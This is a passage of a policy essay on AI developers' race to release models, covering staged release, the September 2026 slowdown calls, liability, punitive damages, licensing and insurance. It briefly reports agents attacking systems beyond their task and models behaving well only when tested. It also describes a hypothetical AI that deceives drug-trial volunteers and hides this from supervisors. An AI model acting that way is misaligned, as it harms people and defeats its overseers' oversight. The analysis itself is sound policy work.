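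Amodei has an obvious interest in this account. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach objects that rival companies may have adopted similar safety policies because they faced the same pressure from regulators. But staff have also acted publicly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in favour of pacing development. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that in September the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry after working at OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. The timing suggests that staff can add to the pressure, though Amodei gave other reasons for his call.

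### Learning from a gradual release

A developer can hold back while still letting a limited number of customers use a model. Some faults are so rare that only wide use is likely to reveal them. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the company then opens the model to 10,000 customers who have 30 conversations each, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Customers will also try things the testers never thought of, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test is more likely to show its faults in ordinary use.

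On this view, a small early release can reduce the expected harm of a later, larger one by more than spending the same time in the laboratory would. The company also earns money while it learns, so its commercial interest partly coincides with the public's. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019.

The method works only if the company notices the fault, which Anthropic failed to do for months with its visa-filing agent. The first users also bear the risk, so the method suits only faults that they can survive and the company can reverse. A rival's launch may tempt the company to widen access before rare faults have had time to appear.

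### The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview

Gradual access can also give people time to prepare for a model that works as intended. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a computer network. Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find weaknesses in software. Before the model's public release, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

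Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this choice as a contest between attackers and defenders. An attacker must find a flaw and build a way to exploit it. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance of success. These average times follow from the paper's estimated weekly chances for a single flaw, leaving out attackers who work backwards from a published patch:

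| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both sides use Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both sides | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Only the defender | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Giving both sides the new model speeds up attackers more than defenders, because defenders have more steps to complete. Defenders get the patch out first only if they have early access. Landolt and colleagues find that the best head start is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there are two. The 24-week head start cuts the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. Some head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the estimated capabilities.

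The exact length of the delay is not very reliable. The weekly chances came from an AI model playing a panel of five experts, and there is no public data on what delay costs a developer. Landolt and colleagues chose a cost from the range in which neither an immediate release nor the longest possible delay would be the obvious answer.

More importantly, the developer in the model counts the defenders' losses as its own. The result is therefore a good argument that staged access benefits the public, but it doesn't show that a company interested only in profit would choose it. Project Glasswing shows that a company has chosen staged access at least once.

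The model also leaves out rival developers, who could end the defenders' head start by releasing an equally capable system. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced a new model that outside developers could use the same day. By the next day, Forlini reported, the new model ranked first in cybersecurity tests run by Vals, an independent firm.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

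On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) came first and gave two main reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the incident involving Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

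Both reasons amount to a claim that the danger had risen, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. Amodei also thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He wrote that with current models, an extra year or two could make a serious failure much less likely.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own. First, the company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with governments helping where the law might otherwise stop competitors from cooperating. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies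 could slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he also promised to admit outside evaluators. He welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law, or for an exemption from competition law, before working on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. He said that if they didn't, he would see the appeal as an attempt to win rules that favoured them, or as an election-season trick.

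Developers continued to announce and release new products. By the end of September OpenAI had announced Dots, a competitor to Meta's Muse. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, and Zuckerberg again rejected pacing. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available the next day, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 later in the autumn.

None of these releases clearly broke a promise. Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they were, which allows for new releases. The companies had not agreed on a speed that anyone could check. OpenAI's second training pause began eight days after the calls, and the company later let in outside evaluators, as Altman had promised.

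### Willing to slow down, but only together

The steps in Amodei's plan that would slow a company the most depend on other companies taking part. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported Anthropic's earlier view that a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined and could credibly show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down at all.

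Even if such offers are sincere, they fit two situations. A company may be willing to go slowly as long as its rivals do, as in the middle band of Fudenberg and Koh's model. It then needs only good evidence that they have slowed. Or it may prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race but gain most by racing while the others wait, as in the models where an early arrival wins the prize. It would then break the agreement unless something deterred it, so penalties are essential only in this second situation. A company in either situation could truthfully say that it would slow down if everyone else did, so the offers alone don't show whether penalties are needed.

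The companies' actions in 2026 are more informative. The first step of Amodei's plan slows a developer only a little, and OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks or less. None of the four leaders promised in September to slow development regardless of what their rivals did. If fear of disaster alone were enough to restrain a leader, at least one of them should have been willing to make that promise.

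Meta is a harder test of the pacing profile. Forlini describes it as the weakest link, whose refusal could undo a slowdown by everyone else. Under the profile, a company that is behind should race to catch up. But the profile fails if the company keeps racing after it has caught up, and Zuckerberg still rejects a coordinated slowdown even though he says Meta has now reached the frontier.

This record fits the race view better when companies act alone, but they might still keep an agreement they could verify. In November, Amodei still called the "Race to the Top" a powerful way to counter a race to the bottom, but he also proposed legislation that would require audits and outside evaluators and set speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

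## The case for making developers pay for the harm they risk

Supporters of liability want to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, so that each has a reason to slow down even when its rivals don't. How well this works depends on how likely a developer is to have to pay and how much it gains by being first.

### Dividing damages by the chance of paying

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who compare their gain from an offence with the expected penalty. If wardens catch one car in ten, a $100 parking fine amounts to an expected penalty of $10, which won't deter a driver who saves $15 by parking illegally. The city can raise the expected penalty to $20 by doubling either the fine or the patrols. Raising the fine usually uses fewer resources, because a fine only transfers money from the driver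 to the city, while patrols take up people's time.

A developer deciding whether to delay a release faces a similar comparison. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which more testing would reduce the chance of harm, *q* the chance that a court makes the developer pay if the harm happens, *D* the damages, and *G* the developer's gain from releasing early. Waiting is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *q* × *D* > *G*.

Ordinary damages cover only the victim's loss, *H*. A developer that escapes liability two times out of three therefore expects to pay for only a third of the harm it does. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed setting total damages, *D*, at the loss divided by the chance of liability, *q*, so that *D* = *H*/*q*. If the loss is $30 million and the chance is one in three, the court awards $90 million, of which $60 million is punitive. The developer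 pays three times the loss in one case out of three, so on average it pays for exactly the harm it does.

The rule depends on a good estimate of *q*. If the court thinks developers escape liability in two cases in three when they really escape it in nine in ten, they will pay for only 30% of the harm. The estimate is likely to be worst where harm is hard to trace, as it often is with AI. Another obstacle is that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil said courts had not followed Polinsky and Shavell's advice, though he thinks they should.

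### Care in testing and the decision to release

Shavell's earlier *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for an accident and so has no reason to make fewer trips. Strict liability gives the driver a reason both to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the danger.

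In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or needed to go out at all. Releasing a model this month rather than later is more like deciding to make the trip than like speeding or texting. A developer that ran all the usual tests would therefore probably owe nothing under negligence if someone then got round its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. Strict liability would make the developer pay, so it might wait for better safeguards. It would also have a reason to invent precautions that courts don't yet know enough to require.

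Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. If a model helps scientists find a medicine, its developer collects only part of the value. Making the developer pay for all the harm could then prevent releases that would do more good than harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that governments can subsidise the useful work directly, without excusing developers from the harm they do. That works if the subsidy goes to the medicine, but a general subsidy for AI products would increase the reward for releasing them early.

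### Two labs and one launch

Shavell's analysis does not include a race between developers. To add one, suppose two labs have each finished a model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for a few more months. If both release now, each earns $2.0 billion, and if both wait, each earns $1.8 billion. If only one releases now, it earns $3.0 billion and its rival earns $0.9 billion. The extra testing would cut each lab's chance of causing a $10 billion accident by eight percentage points. The accident would hurt only outsiders, so each early release costs them $0.8 billion on average.

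These are one lab's profits in billions of dollars, after any expected penalty for releasing early:

| The lab's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Release, no penalty | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Release, expected penalty of 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Release, expected penalty of 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Without a penalty, each lab does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. So both release and together earn $4.0 billion, at an expected cost to outsiders of $1.6 billion. If both waited, they would together earn $3.6 billion without adding to the danger. Waiting would be better by $1.2 billion overall, though each lab would earn $0.2 billion less.

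Now suppose that courts make each lab pay the full expected harm of $0.8 billion. Both labs still release. After the charge, a lab earns $2.2 billion by releasing and $1.8 billion by waiting if its rival waits, or $1.2 billion and $0.9 billion if its rival releases. They do so because of business stealing. Before the charge, a lab that releases while its rival waits gains $1.2 billion, but the rival loses $0.9 billion of business, so together they gain only $0.3 billion. The charge is much larger than this joint gain but smaller than the releasing lab's own gain.

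If its rival releases, a lab does better by waiting when the expected penalty is above $1.1 billion. If its rival waits, the lab earns the same either way at $1.2 billion and does better by waiting only above that. Between those two figures, one lab releases and the other waits. Above $1.2 billion, waiting is the best choice whatever the rival does.

The necessary penalty therefore depends on the lab's gain, not on the victims' losses, which determine compensation. A court could set the right penalty here by taking away the $1.2 billion gained from going first, if it always caught the lab. Gan's simulation also suggests that making companies pay for harm can greatly reduce the danger of a race without reducing it enough. When the companies counted all the danger they added but still raced for the prize, the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half but stayed far above its level under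 a common pace.

### From an expected penalty to a fine

The fine needed to produce an expected penalty of $1.2 billion depends on what triggers it. Suppose a lab is fined only after an accident, and only one time in three. An early release that raises the chance of an accident by eight percentage points then raises the chance of a fine by about 2.7 points, so the fine must be $45 billion. If a regulator instead punishes skipped testing half the time, a fine of $2.4 billion is enough.

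| Sanction | Amount, $ billion | Expected cost of releasing early, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation after an accident, one time in three | 10 | 0.27 |
| The same, with Polinsky and Shavell's correction | 30 | 0.8 |
| A sanction after an accident that makes both labs wait, one time in three | 45 | 1.2 |
| A fine for skipped testing, half the time | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Polinsky and Shavell's correction accounts for $30 billion of the $45 billion, and the remaining $15 billion offsets business stealing. Few companies could pay that much, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a lab, making it several times larger adds little deterrence.

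The smaller fine depends on the regulator knowing which tests are worth requiring, because a lab can satisfy a bad rule by running useless tests. Damages leave the choice of precautions to the developer, which usually knows its own model best.

A negligence rule could deter somewhat more than the table indicates. Suppose the extra testing cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, and a perfectly informed court treats skipping it as negligent. A lab that tests then pays nothing, while a lab that skips testing faces an expected penalty of $1.0 billion because it pays for every accident, including those that testing would not have prevented. That is still too little to stop the race. If victims must prove that the missing test would have prevented their injury, the expected penalty falls back to $0.8 billion.

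### What this game leaves out

The figures above leave out any benefit users get from earlier access beyond what they pay for it. If that benefit were more than $0.5 billion for the first early release, the release would be justified, because the benefit and the labs' extra $0.3 billion of profit would together exceed the $0.8 billion of expected harm. A $1.2 billion penalty, which is large enough to end the race, would still block the release, while a charge equal to the expected harm would let it go ahead.

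The labs also meet only once in the game, whereas real developers compete launch after launch. Without a penalty, both labs prefer racing together to waiting together. With a penalty of $0.8 billion, each lab earns $1.2 billion if both race and $1.8 billion if both wait, so both would gain from an agreement to wait. A lab that broke the agreement would gain $0.4 billion at that launch but lose $0.6 billion at every later one if its rival never trusted it again. Damages too small to stop a single race might therefore help developers keep such an agreement, if competition law allowed them to make one.

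### A disaster that hurts every developer

An accident in the game hurts only outsiders. One might expect a lab to be more careful if a disaster would hurt the lab too, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that this fear can have no effect on when a developer deploys. The argument concerns two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. With probability *π* the system is safe and brings in a prize worth *V*. Otherwise each player suffers a loss *D*. The leader also pays an investment cost *I*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

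Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from disaster appears in both, so it cancels out, and the player prefers to lead whenever *πV* > *I*, however large the disaster would be.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the investment costs $10 billion and a disaster would cost each player $100 billion. Each player then has an expected loss from disaster of $20 billion, whoever deploys. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. But the leader doesn't break even until the prize reaches $37.5 billion, and the prize doesn't cover the investment and both players' expected losses from disaster until it reaches $62.5 billion. With a prize of $30 billion, the leader expects to lose $6 billion and the follower $20 billion, so each would rather lead.

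Tan calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region". If the disaster would cost each player $200 billion instead, the region would run from $12.5 billion to $62.5 billion. Greater danger makes deployment less worthwhile, but it doesn't make anyone wait.

A private charge works differently because only the leader pays it. If the leader owes an extra amount *L* when its system proves unsafe, it prefers to lead only when

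*πV* > *I* + (1 − *π*)*L*.

In the example, a charge of $100 billion raises the prize at which players deploy from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion. A charge of $200 billion raises it to $62.5 billion, the point at which the prize covers the danger to both players. That charge is Tan's threshold, *L* = 2*D*, or twice what a disaster would cost each player. The threshold leaves out harm to everyone else, so if a disaster would also cost the public $500 billion, the charge would have to be $700 billion.

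Tan concedes that nobody could post a sum equal to twice the cost of global ruin, but points out that any charge would delay deployment somewhat. Under the proposal, developers would deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. The formula doesn't quite match this, because in it the leader pays only when the system is unsafe. If the leader were certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a $40 billion deposit would have the same effect as the $200 billion charge. For much the same reason, the fine for skipped testing in the two-lab game is smaller than the fine after an accident.

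Sharing the prize would also delay deployment. In the example, promising the follower 40% of the prize would delay it by as much as the $200 billion charge. Promising 20% would halve the charge required, to $100 billion. The two measures work well together because sharing reduces what a player gains by going early, while the charge increases what it risks.

Confidence in one's own safety work makes the race worse. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 75%. It believes that going first would save it $5 billion in expected losses from disaster, so it will deploy for a prize of only $6.25 billion. This "saviour premium" grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers most worried about catastrophe could be the quickest to deploy. In this example, a private charge of $25 billion would cancel the premium.

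### Why greater danger stops one race and not the other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can control their pace, gives nearly the opposite result, because a high enough risk in their model rules out racing. The two models differ in what happens when one firm holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system instead, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back to the safety level avoids the danger at least until its rival catches up.

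The better model depends on how close the rival is. Two labs a week apart with similar safeguards are close to Tan's case. A lab with a six-month lead can gain several months of safety by slowing down, so it is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's. Tan accepts that a leader could concentrate on safety if reliable monitoring showed its rival was far behind, but expects a rush to deploy once the gap closes.

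Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players can both hold back if the risk from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to the RAND players choosing before the race has begun, when each can still make its restraint depend on the other's.

Charging the developer helps in either setting, but in different ways. In Tan's race, only a private charge or a shared prize can make a developer wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may pace themselves without any penalty, but the two note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses as well as their own. Penalties would matter most in their model when the danger was small for the companies and large for everyone else.

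### Damages for near misses

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would frighten developers into slowing down, because it would raise both players' estimates of *D*, which cancels out. The disaster would help slow them down if it led governments to impose a private charge. Weil's proposal would put that charge into law beforehand, by making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

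Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary damages cannot cover most of the expected harm from AI, because it lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. After such a disaster, the developer would be bankrupt or there would be no working court to hear a lawsuit. Weil would have American law treat the training and deployment of powerful, poorly understood AI systems as "abnormally dangerous", like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would then be strictly liable for harm they could afford to pay for. If an accident small enough to compensate could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk.

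Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for which the developer owes $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives a further $20 million.

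In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, each plaintiff's punitive damages are

*N* × (*c*/*C*) × (*e*/*E*).

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. The first fraction divides the plaintiff's own harm, *c*, by the total compensable harm one would have expected from the system, *C*. The second compares *e*, how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, with *E*, the average for all such injuries. If a precaution halves both the injury and the catastrophic risk, *e* is 1. If it halves the injury but cuts the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2.

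Suppose that half the harm in the drug trial came from the system's deception and half from ordinary dosing errors. If *e* is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the errors, its average is 0.6. The people the system deceived would share about $1.67 billion, and the victims of dosing errors would share about $0.33 billion. The developer would therefore have the most reason to prevent deception, the kind of failure that could one day cause a catastrophe.

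The $2 billion award in the example is too small unless a near miss of this kind was certain. If only one such deployment in five would lead to one, the award must be $10 billion for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. The formula includes this correction if *C* is the harm expected beforehand, but not if the court adds up the harm that occurred. The correction is the same division that Polinsky and Shavell use, with the chance of a near miss in place of the chance of liability.

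Estimating *N* is harder still. Weil suggests testing whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Jurors would then hear competing experts. In the AXRP interview he argued that the estimates could be rough as long as they weren't consistently too high or too low. He also argues that a regulator would have to make a similar guess before the system had failed and revealed something about the danger.

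Weil thinks that courts might accept strict liability for AI, but that legislatures would probably have to change the rules on punitive damages. In a February 2026 talk, he was still presenting the proposal, along with a requirement for insurance coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities (Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2026).

### Preventing only the small incidents

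A developer that pays for near misses could try to prevent them without reducing the risk of catastrophe. It might, for instance, train its drug-trial system never to deceive volunteers and still not know whether the system would deceive its supervisors when more was at stake. Weil said in the AXRP interview that this possible failure of his scheme worries him.

Weil replies that the formula would give the developer little reward for doing so. Punitive damages depend on *N*, the catastrophic risk. If the developer halves the number of near misses without reducing *N*, the punitive damages for each remaining one double, and the expected total stays at $2 billion. The developer can avoid that bill only by reducing the catastrophic risk or by eliminating compensable harm altogether. Weil also stresses that the expectation of paying is what deters developers, so if the rule worked perfectly,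 they would be so careful that no court ever had to apply it.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the developer can pay the larger awards. In the interview, Weil put the largest available liability insurance policies at about $10 billion. That equals the required award when one deployment in five produces a near miss. If the developer suppresses near misses until only one deployment in fifty produces one, the required award rises to $100 billion. A developer that could pay no more than $10 billion would then expect to pay only $0.2 billion for the $2 billion risk it had created, 90% less than before, even though a catastrophe would be no less likely. The court would also have to notice that near misses had become rarer and raise its awards accordingly.

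Weil concedes a version of this limit. If the greatest insurable loss is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times that large, or $10 trillion. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover at most $100 billion. The worst case is a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because there would be no earlier near misses for which its developer could be made to pay.

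### Harm done by spurring rivals

Even a court with perfect information would struggle to hold a developer liable for making its competitors less careful. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower labs catch up. The leading labs may respond by moving faster and taking fewer precautions. If one of their systems then hurts somebody, Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first developer liable. He suggests that Meta may have put this pressure on its rivals when it published Llama 3.1.

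Suppose one lab's early release leads a second lab, which would otherwise have waited, to release early too. With the figures from the two-lab game, the first lab has added $1.6 billion of expected harm, half of it through its rival, but courts would charge it $0.8 billion at most. The second lab would pay for its own half, but by then it might have more to lose by waiting.

The same problem arises across borders. Weil notes that developers may move to countries with weaker liability, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign company with few assets where they live. If one of the two labs were beyond the courts' reach and released early, a penalty of $1.2 billion would still make the other wait. But the lab that waited would earn $1.1 billion less than if it had released early without a penalty, and its waiting would remove only half of the added danger. Weil suggests treaties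 under which countries enforce one another's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

Governments are even harder to deter, since they can often refuse to be sued and their officials care more about politics than about damages. Liability also doesn't pay a developer for safety research that its rivals can copy, so Weil would add prizes and subsidies. To address the race itself, Weil suggests international coordination and exemptions from competition law, which would let developers agree to slow down together.

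## The case for permission before release instead of penalties afterwards

Supporters of licensing begin with disasters too large for any developer to pay for, which Weil's scheme cannot address. They argue that a developer fears a penalty only up to the amount it could lose. They therefore want a government to examine the most capable models and decide whether developers may release them.

### What a court could take

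A company that cannot pay the damages it owes is *judgment-proof*. Suppose a disaster would cause $200 billion of harm and the developer has $20 billion that a court could seize. The developer loses $20 billion whether the court awards $20 billion or $200 billion, so it feels at most a tenth of the harm. If *A* is the amount a court could take, the condition under which waiting pays becomes

Δ*p* × *q* × min(*D*, *A*) > *G*,

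where min(*D*, *A*) is the smaller of the damages and the developer's assets.

If more testing would cut the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would lower expected harm by $1 billion but save the developer at most $100 million in expected damages. If courts held the developer liable only one time in three, the saving would be $33 million.

The limit also affects which precautions a developer takes. A safeguard could reduce the damage from $200 billion to $50 billion without making the disaster less likely. At a 1% chance of disaster, that safeguard would be worth $1.5 billion to the public but nothing to the developer, which would lose its $20 billion either way.

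Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) complicates the argument for strict liability. If the extra testing costs $150 million and courts make no mistakes, a developer under strict liability won't test, because testing reduces its expected liability by only $100 million. Under negligence it will, because a developer that tests owes nothing and so avoids an expected loss of $200 million (1% of $20 billion). Negligence can therefore make a developer with the same limited wealth take more care, provided that the court knows which tests were reasonable. If the testing cost $250 million, it would still be well worth doing for the public, but neither rule would make the developer do it.

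A developer's market value overstates what a court could collect. Much of that value is expected profit, which a disaster would wipe out. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth, and a company can put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. Lawsuits also take years, so the executives who chose the release date may have sold their shares and left before a court rules. Victims can sometimes sue those executives personally, but no individual could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

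Proving that a model caused the harm may be hard too. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which one. Even if they found out, its developer could argue that the attacker would have got the same help from a rival's model.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, shows how quickly a developer's ability to pay can shrink. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reported that the company was worth $1 billion after an early funding round. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families also sued later. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, listing between $50 million and $100 million in assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than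 $50 million.

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site 404 Media, says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. The company told the court that its high costs and possible liabilities from litigation and dealings with regulators had left it short of cash. A developer losing money at that rate may soon have little for a court to take, whether or not it has been careful.

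Families who sued early were better placed than those who sue later. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to young users, including two suicides, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Google, where Character.AI's founders now work again, can pay even if Character.AI can't. Garcia's case ended in October with a settlement, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

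When a company goes bankrupt, open lawsuits against it normally halt. Claimants then share whatever is left with other creditors, after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. In May, Lovo's bankruptcy paused a lawsuit by voice actors against the company, which makes synthetic voices with AI. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224.

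Claimants can't count on Character.AI's buyers to pay them either. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as the law allows. Character.AI's *Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reported on 2 December that one company had won the auction for the app and the business with a bid of more than $32 million, and that Disney had won a licence and some other assets with a bid of $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million. The court still had to approve both sales, at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. Claimants may recover something, but a single very large verdict could exceed the proceeds of both sales.

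The people in charge had also left. The company hired Karandeep Anand as chief executive in 2025, partly to improve its reputation for safety, and he joined Disney in September 2026, a month before the filing.

Jones describes how a coalition of state attorneys general in the case asked the judge to keep certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale. Such an order works even against a company with no money left. Supporters of licensing want officials to have similar control over a model before anyone gets hurt.

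### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared making people pay for accidents with setting safety rules in advance, and thought the choice depended on four things.

| Consideration | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows much more than officials do | Officials know as much as the company, or more |
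| Ability to pay | The company could pay for the worst likely harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
| Cost of running the system | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Officials can check the activity cheaply |

A developer that causes one of the worst harms from frontier AI may be unable to pay for the damage or may never be sued, and both possibilities favour regulation over liability. The same two considerations favour liability for many smaller harms. If a chatbot gives a customer ruinous tax advice, for example, the victim knows whom to sue and a large developer can easily pay.

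Liability is usually cheaper to administer than a permission system, because regulators who grant permission have to check careful and careless companies alike. Frontier AI is an exception because there are so few developers to check. The loss to users from waiting for a model may be much larger than the expense of examining it.

Knowledge is the hardest of the four to judge. A developer knows its own model best but may not know enough. Anthropic, for example, took months to discover what its visa-filing agent had done. Officials may know more about criminals and foreign governments, and they can compare incidents across companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. They wanted compulsory independent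 evaluations. On Shavell's reasoning, officials' ignorance is a reason to prefer liability unless such evaluations can give them the knowledge they lack, so the case for permission depends heavily on how good the tests are.

In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that a moderate rule combined with liability can work better than either alone. The rule sets a minimum level of safety for companies that have little to fear from lawsuits, and the threat of damages makes companies with unusually high risks do more. This is an argument against letting a licence protect its holder from being sued, because a developer with that protection would have less reason to fix a danger that the examiner had missed.

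Requiring permission before release can also remove part of the reward for racing. In the two-lab game, only an expected penalty of about $1.2 billion could reliably make both labs wait. If neither lab may release a model until an examiner has seen the extra test results, neither can win business by skipping the tests. The examiner has to know which tests matter, but nobody has to estimate the labs' profits or collect $45 billion after an accident. The labs might still hurry to be first in the queue for examination.

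### Compulsory insurance as a middle course

A government could instead require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. An insurer can charge for risk in advance, while the developer can still pay and can still decide whether to release.

Suppose an accident would cost $30 billion, the developer has $20 billion, and $120 million of testing would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose also an insurer covers the whole loss and charges a premium equal to the loss it expects.

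| Situation | What the developer saves by testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million in expected damages | No |
| The insurer can see the testing | $150 million, as the premium falls from $300 million to $150 million | Yes |
| The insurer can't see the testing | Nothing, as the premium stays the same | No |

A developer with a well-informed insurer saves the full amount by which it reduces expected harm. If the insurer is badly informed, the developer has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance. Economists call this loss of care *moral hazard*.

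In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, adjust premiums to the customer's risk, inspect the customer's work, and refuse cover to companies that ignore a safety code. They sometimes pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But Trout also collects criticisms of insurers for underpricing cover to win customers, rewarding box-ticking, or encouraging customers to hide information that could be used against them in court.

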